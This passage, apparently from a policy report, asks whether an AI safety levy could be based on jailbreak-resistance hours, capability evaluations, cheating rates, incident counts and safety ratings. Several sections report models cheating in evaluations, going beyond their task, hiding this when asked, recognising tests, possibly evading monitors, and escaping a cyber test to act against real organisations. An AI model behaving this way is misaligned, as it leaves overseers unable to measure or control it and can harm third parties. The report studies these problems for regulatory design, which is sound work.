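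A regulator could try to measure six things in place of kilograms:

| Metric | Unit | Who measures it | Would a second measurement agree? | Cheapest way to improve the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance of safeguards to attack | hours an expert needs to break them | outside testers | Poorly, since attackers learn | Defend only the categories that testers try |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | tasks solved, or length of task | developers and outside testers | Only with the same tools, budget and scoring rule | Test with weak tools |
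| Tendency to deceive or exceed instructions | share of test runs | testers, with automated monitors | Varies with the wording of the task | Train the model to behave well in tests |
| Incident counts | number of events | mostly the developer | Nobody can rerun the year | Look less hard |
| Security audits | controls in place, out of a list | auditors | Fairly well for simple items | Narrow the scope of the audit |
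| Safety spending or staff | money or people | accountants | Well | Relabel existing work |

None of the six comes with an agreed output to divide by.

### Hours of expert attack

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

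That fortyfold difference is much larger than the gap between Swedish industries. AISI attributes differences in safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them, and a levy is meant to increase that effort.

The measurement is unreliable. A second team might have needed 2 hours or 20, and the first team can't repeat its own search, because it now knows the attack. Once somebody publishes an attack, the time needed falls to minutes for every model with the same weakness, even though its developer has done nothing worse. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, hours of expert time no longer measure how well a model is protected.

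Hours of resistance to attack also can't be added across developers the way tonnes of emissions can be added across plants. If one model resists attack for 7 hours and another for 10 minutes, a person who wants help with a weapon will use the second. The first developer's extra hours then protect the public only if the second model is less capable or harder to get, but the first developer would collect a rebate for them either way.

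The score also depends on what the experts try to extract. AISI often found safeguards much easier to break outside biological misuse, even on the same model. A levy would therefore have to cover several categories of misuse, and somebody would have to decide how many hours of protection against fraud count as much as one hour of protection against biological weapons. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

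### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models on general ability and on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Many safety scores were strongly correlated with ability and with the computing power used in training. Rebates based on such scores would pay developers for building larger models, which they would do anyway and which may increase the risk.

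Later evidence suggests that a model's resistance to attack is only weakly related to its capability. AISI and the company Gray Swan AI compared how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This is compatible with the 2024 study, which found that many safety benchmarks, but not all, track capability. A regulator could run the same comparison on any proposed metric and reject those that mostly measure capability.

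Passing that check would not establish a link to harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The report adds that many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure, and that no test before release can anticipate every way a model might fail. It also notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantified reliability thresholds, while computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

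For a levy, this leaves the second condition unmet, so a regulator would have no estimate of damage on which to base the rate.

### One model, three scores

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do, such as break into a computer system or plan a laboratory procedure. Some of these tests come closer to measuring harm than others. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering viruses, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who used only the internet. Even this result concerns only written protocols, which are several hard steps away from a weapon.

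METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure that looks more like a physical quantity. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at on half of its attempts, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The unit is clear, and every model faces the same tasks.

In June 2026 the measure became unreliable for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate depended on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic test setup. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task disallows.

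Suppose a regulator set a levy of $1 million for each hour above a pivot of 20 hours and paid a rebate of the same amount for each hour below it.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | rebate of $8.7 million |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | fee of $51 million |
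| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – | fee of over $250 million |

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Charging $10 million per doubling instead of per hour would narrow the range, but OpenAI would still receive a rebate of about $8 million under one rule and pay about $18 million under another and over $37 million under the third.

The scoring rule is only one source of error. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that interval is almost five times the bottom, a larger ratio than that between Sweden's dirtiest and cleanest industries.

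The set of tasks also changes. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it updated 53 others. METR had good reason, since it needed more long tasks to test better models, but a regulator that based a levy on the scores would have to convert old scores into new ones after each change.

A model's measured capability depends as much on the tester's tools as on the tasks. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools or break a task into steps. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a set of software problems by almost 40 percent over a basic setup. In AISI's cyber tests, the best scaffold needed only about 13 percent as much computation as an unoptimised one to reach the same success rate. AISI has found that raising the cap on computation also changes how capable a model appears to be. A developer that paid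 a levy on capability would therefore gain by testing with a plain scaffold and a low cap on computation. Developers want high scores when they sell a model, which limits this incentive somewhat, but they could easily run one set of tests for customers and another for the regulator.

Governments have started to standardise these choices. In July 2026 a network of testing institutes from ten countries and blocs completed its first shared guidance on the choice of benchmarks, the settings for running a model, the scoring criteria and how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will next pay particular attention to agents, whose scores vary most with tools and budgets.

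METR's arrangement with OpenAI would also have to change. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post reporting the results. METR states that it changed no conclusions and that it understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, whereas a Swedish sawmill can't block a laboratory's measurement of its emissions. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

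### Tendencies, and models that recognise a test

A regulator could measure how a model tends to behave instead of what it can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, gives the share of cyber test runs in which a model went outside the scope of the task or broke its rules. All five models tested did so in at least some runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent.

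A rate like this suits a levy for two reasons. It counts attempts per test run, much as an emission intensity measures kilograms per gigawatt-hour. It also seems to depend on how the developer trains the model, because AISI found no clear trend with capability.

An automated monitor, itself an AI model, produced the counts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitor misses some attempts. These misses would not matter if the monitor missed the same share for every model. But if it caught 80 percent of one model's attempts and 50 percent of another's, and reported 14 percent for both, the true rates would be 17.5 and 28 percent, yet the two developers would pay the same. The second developer would also gain from making its model's attempts harder to spot.

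When AISI asked the models, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results, which slows the work. It expects detection to get harder as models improve.

METR adds that the wording of instructions and tasks can change how often a model cheats. Regulators could require the same wording for everyone, but developers would then train their models on it.

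Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so pre-release tests could miss dangerous capabilities. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. In an earlier review of more than 2,700 transcripts, AISI found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed the test and behaved differently.

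Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise laboratory tests. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody at the company intending it, so a regulator could not rely on finding a guilty engineer or suspicious code. In both cases, levy payments would depend on behaviour in the test rather than in ordinary use.

Unlike a chimney, an AI model may learn to evade measurement, so a lower measured rate of misbehaviour does not necessarily mean less harm. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had been able to detect it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. A regulator that saw the rate fall from 14 to 2 percent would have to work out whether the model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour before paying a rebate. METR argues that nobody can determine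 this from pre-release tests alone, without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Charging for reported incidents

Incident counts are less artificial than tests because they record what happened in real use. But incidents have no common unit, since one might be a rude answer and another an attack on a hospital's computers. A regulator could weight each type of incident, as insurers do with injuries. The harder problem is that developers usually learn of incidents first, and a charge would make them pay for each one they reported.

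Suppose two developers are the same size. The regulator charges or pays $1 million for each incident above or below the average number reported.

| | Actual incidents | Share the developer finds | Reported | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20 | 90% | 18 | fee of $3 million |
| Developer B | 60 | 20% | 12 | rebate of $3 million |

B causes three times as many incidents as A but receives money from A. B also has no reason to improve its monitoring, because finding half of its incidents instead of a fifth would raise its count from 12 to 30.

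A charge per incident would put at risk disclosures like those OpenAI made in 2026. OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, found incidents of deception and of attempts to get around restrictions, and told METR about them. METR counted both the monitoring and the sharing in OpenAI's favour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, also credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious uses that it has disrupted. Each of these disclosures would have raised OpenAI's bill under such a charge, while a company that did no monitoring would have owed nothing.

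Another case from 2026 raises the question of which party an incident should count against. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued the attack. Anthropic had trained the model, but AISI had set up the test. If the levy charged Anthropic, developers would have a reason to give outside testers less access.

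American hospitals have a longer record of payments tied to counted harm. Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, cuts payments by 1 percent to the quarter of hospitals that score worst on infections and other harm patients suffer during their stay. Rajaram, Chung and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Characteristics Associated With Penalties*, compared the penalties with a separate quality score based on accreditations, services and other results. Medicare penalised about two-thirds of the hospitals with the highest quality score and about an eighth of those with the lowest. The better hospitals may have treated sicker patients or looked harder for complications, and in either case the count ranked hospitals badly.

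A regulator could charge only for incidents that a developer failed to report. The penalty would have to allow for the chance of escaping detection, as it would for car makers that game a test, but it could be much smaller if developers lost nothing by reporting. The levy would then reward honest reporting but no longer reward having fewer incidents.

### Spending, staff and security

Safety spending and staff numbers satisfy more of the conditions than any test score. Accountants can count dollars and people, the totals can be added across companies, and a second accountant would probably get a similar answer. AISI also found that safeguards mostly reflect the effort and resources behind them, which gives some reason to base the levy on inputs.

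Developers can raise their reported safety staffing or spending by relabelling existing work. A company with 2,000 technical staff could move 100 engineers who work on answer quality into a safety department and raise the reported share of its staff working on safety by 5 percentage points. It could defend the move, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A subsidy on safety spending also pays more to a company that spends $50 million on a filter than to one that builds an equally good filter for $5 million. Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge rewarded cheap reductions, because a plant that cut emissions at no cost by adjusting its combustion kept the savings.

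Security audits examine what a company has done with the money. An auditor can check whether staff need two people's approval to copy a model's weights, or whether the company logs every access, and a second auditor should find the same. But the result is a count of controls, and having ten controls instead of five does not necessarily halve the likelihood of theft. A company can also limit the audit to systems it expects to pass.

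### Checks with a yes-or-no answer

The best reply to all these objections is that a levy doesn't have to measure safety on a continuous scale. An auditor could check whether a developer let outside testers in before release, monitors its agents, and reported known incidents within the deadline, and the regulator could charge a fixed sum for each missing safeguard. Sweden already ties money to yes-or-no questions like these through its rules on instrument checks.

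Companies have already committed to many of the safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which commitments appear in the policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies include measures against misuse of deployed models, and eleven include protection of model weights.

A checklist that nearly everyone passes would move almost no money between developers. It would also treat unequal safeguards alike. The two models that AISI compared both had safeguards against biological misuse, so both would have passed a check for such safeguards, although one model's safeguards took about forty times as long to defeat.

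The answer to a yes-or-no question also depends on its wording. METR found some commitment to accountability in all twelve policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also examined twelve developers, but gave seven of them zero for internal audit. Its 65 criteria produced overall scores between 8 and 34 percent, which a levy could use. But the paper acknowledges that the scoring involves subjective judgement, that it records the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that written commitments may not reflect practice, so a regulator would have to inspect what companies do.

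In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues sent independent teams to repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat tests found that 59 percent did. The pollutant had a physical unit, a legal limit and established instruments, so the failure came from plants paying their own auditors.

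In a two-year experiment, the regulator assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and re-tested some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The Gujarat readings could lead to legal sanctions but not to payments between competitors, so the experiment does not show how auditors would behave under a levy. Its remedies would still be easy to copy. An AI regulator could assign testers to developers, re-test some of the results and publish the findings without the developers' approval. A levy fund could pay the testers from the share it kept for administration, much as a central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat.

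## How far published safety ratings of AI developers agree

A regulator that can't settle on one safety metric could instead use a safety rating, which combines many indicators and judgments about a company. Several organisations already rate AI developers. Before basing payments on one of these ratings, the regulator would need to know whether a second careful rater would rank the companies in the same order.

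### How each rating is made

The AI Safety Index has the widest scope. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. It covers nine companies, with 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks
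- existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The institute's staff gathered public documents, sent each company a survey of 35 questions, and passed the evidence to seven outside experts.

The experts gave the companies letter grades in the domains they were assigned to review, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

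The domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so some indicators have much more influence than others. If the experts weighed the indicators within a domain evenly, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing 1/60. One of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

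SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, first used grades out of five, which it described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. A later study by SaferAI's Stelling and colleagues uses percentages and covers only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. One researcher scored three of its four dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises score higher than wording such as "we may consider". The four dimensions count equally, and the weights are public. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its own ratings in July 2026. The study is older and assesses Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

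AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scores companies on a wider set of practices, including their safety research. He has not updated it since September 2025. In April 2026 a UC Berkeley assessment checked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a list of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the four companies followed the practices to varying degrees, but the article gives no scores for this assessment.

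### The scores side by side

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | – |
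| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |

The four companies without a percentage had published no framework to score.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders match, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Five companies appear in both the index and the framework study. Only Google DeepMind and Meta swap places between the July 2026 index and the study, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 0.9. The December 2025 index is closer in time to the study, but it also put Meta behind xAI, which lowers ρ to 0.7.

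With only five companies, these figures are weak evidence of agreement. Two random rankings of five companies would have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 24, and 0.7 or more about one time in nine. Some of the agreement is also to be expected, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, although its own experts do the grading.

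Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave overall scores of 20 percent to Google DeepMind and 5 percent to Meta. The index also places Google DeepMind above Meta, but their own ratings place Meta higher. Two companies are too few to estimate a correlation.

### Three sources of disagreement

Investors have had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), compared the ESG ratings of six agencies across hundreds of companies. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. They split the disagreement into three parts:

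- Scope, where raters include different things, caused 38 percent.
- Measurement, where raters judge the same thing differently, caused 56 percent.
- Weight, where raters disagree about how much each thing should count, caused 6 percent.

The same calculation on the AI scores gives a correlation of 0.87 between the framework study and the July 2026 index, and 0.83 between the study and the December 2025 index. These correlations are higher than the ESG figures, but they are based on five companies that differ widely. Five companies are too few to estimate what percentage of the disagreement comes from each cause, though all three causes appear in the ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta.

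Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scope. They count only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while the other ratings also count things such as safety research and model cards, in which companies report how they tested a model. They found that Meta's framework described threats and post-release monitoring in more detail than Google DeepMind's, which relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

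Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the raters also disagreed about the frameworks themselves. In the domain of the December 2025 index that uses SaferAI's indicators, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Google DeepMind's safety framework a C+ and Meta's a D+.

The raters also described xAI's framework differently. The institute credited it with quantitative thresholds, while Stelling and colleagues noted that the final version dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Both can be right if they mean different thresholds, but xAI's score would depend on which ones the rater considered.

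The order of Meta and Google DeepMind also depends on how the dimensions are weighted, because their totals are so close. The framework study gives each of its four dimensions a weight of 25 percent. Meta is 1 point ahead of Google DeepMind on identifying risks, 6 ahead on analysing them and 3 ahead on governance, but 7 behind on treating risks (the safeguards themselves). If treating risks counted for about a third and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would come out ahead. Anthropic would lose first place to OpenAI if governance counted for less than about 19 percent.

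The overall order in the July 2026 index is more robust. Google DeepMind's grade is higher than Meta's in all six domains, so it ranks above Meta under any weighting of the domains. The weights matter more further down the ranking. xAI scores higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment and safety frameworks, but it has an F for current harms and they each have a C-, so its place depends on how much weight current harms receive.

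### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Readers could easily take these moves for changes in how the two companies behave.

The rank correlation between the two editions is 0.79 for the eight companies that appear in both. Nearly all of that comes from the top three, which kept their order. Among the other five the correlation is 0.1, so their order in December was almost no help in predicting their order in July. Their December scores were within 0.19 of one another on a scale that runs to 4.3.

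Changes in the companies' conduct probably explain part of the movement in ratings. Meta published a framework with more detail on threats and ran more evaluations of its models. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But several other things also changed between the editions.

Five companies answered the survey for each edition, and only xAI and Meta changed whether they answered. xAI answered for the December edition but not the July one, and Meta did the reverse. Over the same period, xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D and Meta's rose from D- to D+. These changes account for about 0.17 of xAI's overall fall of 0.52 and 0.10 of Meta's overall rise of 0.22, though they may not be entirely due to the survey. Survey answers also provide evidence on whistleblowing and outside testing, which count in other domains.

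The survey can't explain everything, because DeepSeek answered neither time and fell by 0.55, more than xAI did.

The institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. These additions probably had little to do with xAI's and Meta's moves, because xAI already had an F in that domain and Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D- while its overall score rose.

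Two experts left the panel and one joined, reducing it from eight to seven. If five experts grade every domain, and a newcomer replaces one of them and grades a company one full grade lower in each domain than their predecessor did, the company's overall score falls by 0.2 without any change in its conduct. That is more than the 0.19 gap between fourth and eighth place in December. The institute also gave the July panel a new summary of American state laws as background, which may have changed what some experts expected of companies.

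To separate these effects, the institute could ask the current panel to regrade the previous edition's evidence. Any difference from the old grades would come from changes in the experts and their instructions, and the rest of the change in grades between editions would come from new evidence.

Ratings can still disagree when the criteria are detailed. Evidence files from the index's Summer 2025 edition contain percentage scores on what appear to be the same criteria that Stelling and colleagues later used. The risk analysis scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) are 5 to 10 points higher than Stelling and colleagues' scores for all five companies. The governance scores in the institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) are much closer to theirs.

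| | Risk analysis, July 2025 | Risk analysis, later study | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 48% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 34% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 31% | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| Meta | 36% | 27% | 15% | 15% |
| xAI | 31% | 21% | 23% | 16% |

Some companies may have weakened their promises, as xAI did when it dropped its draft thresholds. But five companies are unlikely to have done so at once, so the scoring probably became stricter. At least one criterion did, since the earlier version covered whether a company had defined how much risk it would accept for "most" risks, and the later version changed this to "all" risks. Under a levy with a fixed pivot, that change alone could raise every company's bill.

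### Agreement among the index's experts

The institute publishes the average of its experts' grades but not the grades themselves. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an average of 2.0 came from five experts who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A, one who gave a D+ and two who gave a D- or lower.

The experts' comments suggest that they disagreed about companies that publish little. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

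To measure agreement, a researcher would need a table of every expert's grade for every company in every domain. The institute could replace the names with numbers. Krippendorff's alpha would suit such a table, because it works with ordered grades and allows for gaps where an expert did not grade a domain. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often ask for at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of judgments.

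A high alpha would not be enough to set a levy, because payments depend on how far apart the companies are. Experts could produce a high alpha if they all agreed that Anthropic is far ahead of Mistral, even while disagreeing about every pair of companies in between. A regulator would also need the margin of error on each score.

Suppose that five experts grade each domain and that their grades for one company typically differ from its average by 0.7, about two steps on the letter scale. The calculation then runs as follows:

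1. The average of five grades has a standard error of 0.7/√5, or about 0.31.
2. An overall score from six domains has a standard error of 0.31/√6, or about 0.13, if the errors in different domains are unrelated.
3. The gap between two companies has a standard error of 0.13 × √2, or about 0.18.
4. A gap has to be about twice that, or 0.36, before a regulator can be fairly sure which company is ahead.

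In the July 2026 index, three of the eight gaps between developers ranked next to each other would pass: Anthropic over OpenAI (0.38), Google DeepMind over Meta (0.69) and Meta over Z.ai (0.44). The other five would not, including Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud.

The second step is optimistic because it assumes that errors cancel across domains. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that a rater's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives on particular topics. If an expert who thinks well of Anthropic grades it generously in every domain, the errors don't cancel. The gap would then have to be about 0.9, and none of the eight would pass.

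The other raters don't provide independent sets of scores to compare either. Stelling and colleagues had several researchers review every score until few disagreements remained, which makes the scores more consistent but produces only one set. AI Lab Watch relies on one person's judgment. A regulator could cheaply get a first estimate of agreement by having two teams score the same frameworks without seeing each other's results.

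### What the raters designed their scores for

None of the raters designed their scores to set payments. The Future of Life Institute describes its index as a comparison for specialists and the public. According to beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, SaferAI aims to improve risk management and make companies more accountable. Stelling and colleagues hope that low scores will embarrass companies into improving and show them where to start. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought them much better than nothing, and that he mostly saw his site as a collection of information. One reader asked him what a score of 37 percent meant.

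Some features that suit published ratings would cause problems in a levy. The Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a full whistleblowing policy. This advice helps companies that want to improve, but under a levy they could also use it to find the cheapest way to cut their bills.

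Letter grades change in steps, so a small change in score can change the grade. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, and its grade in the July scorecard dropped from C+ to C. A levy based on letter grades would have charged OpenAI for that drop, so a regulator would have to use the underlying scores.

The raters' independence would also come under more scrutiny. David Krueger, one of the index's experts, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's website. He may be right, and the institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but a company ordered to pay a rival would quote him in court as evidence of bias. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and G42 then came third in the framework study with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.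 Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, but a rater that sets payments would have to stop advising the companies it rates.

Ratings also go out of date. The July 2026 index used evidence up to 3 June, before OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted cyber test, which eWeek mentions in its report. The index also marked Z.ai down for having no published framework, but later in 2026 Z.ai staff contributed to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models with public weights.

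### Groups instead of ranks

The case for using the ratings is stronger if a regulator groups companies and ignores the order within each group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ranked first, second and third in the last three editions of the index, despite new indicators and a partly new panel. In July 2026 the third-place score was 0.69 above the fourth, the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking.

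The ratings also disagree about where the groups divide. The framework study puts Google DeepMind with Meta, 13 points behind OpenAI, so a regulator that drew the line at the largest gap would put Google DeepMind in the top group using the index and in the lower group using the framework study. The framework study leaves out companies without a framework, so of the companies with an F in the index in July, it rated only xAI, which had been in fourth place seven months earlier.

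Both editions of the index and the framework study rate Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Meta and xAI by wide margins. A regulator could defend a payment based only on this ordering, at least for those four companies.

Raters could agree and still be wrong, because they rely largely on the same public documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It could not assess spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish it. A developer that protected its weights well without disclosing it would get no credit in the index or the framework study.

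## Designing for a handful of firms

Sweden's charge covers about 400 boilers and other production units, whereas the July 2026 AI Safety Index rates nine companies. With so few payers, a refund lowers the effective charge on the largest of them. It also gives firms reasons to keep safety methods to themselves and to agree with one another not to improve.

### What a firm keeps of each kilogram it saves

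Take a firm that emits e kilograms and delivers a share s of the group's output. If its output stays the same, its costs are

c(e) + t × e − s × t × E

The first term is the cost of holding emissions down to e, the second is the charge, and the third is the refund, which is the firm's share of the pot. The group's emissions E include the firm's own, so when the firm removes one more kilogram:

1. Its charge falls by t.
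2. The pot also falls by t.
3. Its refund falls by its share of that, s × t.

The firm therefore saves t × (1 − s), and it stops cleaning when the next kilogram would cost more than that. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner reach the same condition by minimising the firm's total costs. At Sweden's original rate of 40 SEK per kilogram, it gives:

| Firm's share of group output | Part of the charge that remains | Saving per kilogram (SEK) | Worth cleaning at 30 SEK per kilogram? |
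|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 39.6 | Yes |
| 12% | 88% | 35.2 | Yes |
| 20% | 80% | 32 | Yes |
| 40% | 60% | 24 | No |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | No |

The plant in the earlier example, which could clean its emissions for 30 SEK per kilogram, would buy the equipment if it had less than 25 percent of the group's output. With a larger share, it would find it cheaper to keep polluting and pay the charge.

According to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, no single owner in Sweden ever produced more than 12 percent of the output in a year, so at least 88 percent of the charge remained as an incentive. Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, puts the largest share at roughly 2 percent. She may have counted producers separately, whereas the 12 percent figure combines everything under one owner. The owner's share is the one that matters if a head office chooses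 the cleaning equipment for all its plants.

Unequal output shares also make the same reduction more expensive. A firm with 40 percent of output cuts emissions until removing the next kilogram would cost 24 SEK, while a firm with 5 percent continues until it would cost 38 SEK. If the large firm removed one more kilogram and the small firm one less, total emissions would be the same and the cleaning would cost 14 SEK less. An ordinary tax avoids this extra cost because every firm stops at the same cost for the next kilogram.

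A large share of output also weakens the effect on a firm's growth. Fischer shows that the net charge a dirtier-than-average firm pays on each extra unit of output is multiplied by 1 − s. Such a firm with 40 percent of the group's output therefore pays 60 percent as much per extra unit as a tiny firm with the same emission intensity.

### The shares of AI developers

AI developers' shares of output depend on how output is measured. Revenue is the easiest measure to estimate, but the figures are unaudited and come mostly from unnamed sources. They are also annualised, or scaled up from a recent period to a full year.

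The figure in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) is far above the roughly $40 billion in The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Seven weeks is a short time for that much growth, so the two reports may not measure the same thing. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) gives Anthropic's run rate at the end of July.

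Google's and Meta's AI revenue is harder to estimate, because they build AI into products funded by advertising. The table therefore uses guesses for the revenue of all other developers in the group.

| OpenAI's revenue | Other developers' revenue (assumed) | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's share | Incentive left for OpenAI | Incentive left for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | none | 52% | 48% | 48% | 52% |
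| $40 billion | none | 38% | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| $70 billion | $45 billion | 39% | 36% | 61% | 64% |
| $70 billion | $135 billion | 26% | 24% | 74% | 76% |

The two companies would face between about 38 and 76 percent of the levy rate. They would be in the lower half of that range only if the other developers earned almost nothing, so 60 to 75 percent is a more reasonable guess. A developer that earns $2 billion in a group that earns $180 billion would face 99 percent. If most of the risk comes from the companies with the largest sales, the levy would give the weakest incentive to the firms whose improvement matters most.

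The shares would be larger still in a national scheme. Fischer points out that firms can sell on a world market while only the local industry pays the charge, and that the incentive depends on a firm's share of the paying group. A government that covered only the developers based in its territory might have a single payer. In France, for example, the only payer would be Mistral, which would get back everything it paid.

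### When the firms act together

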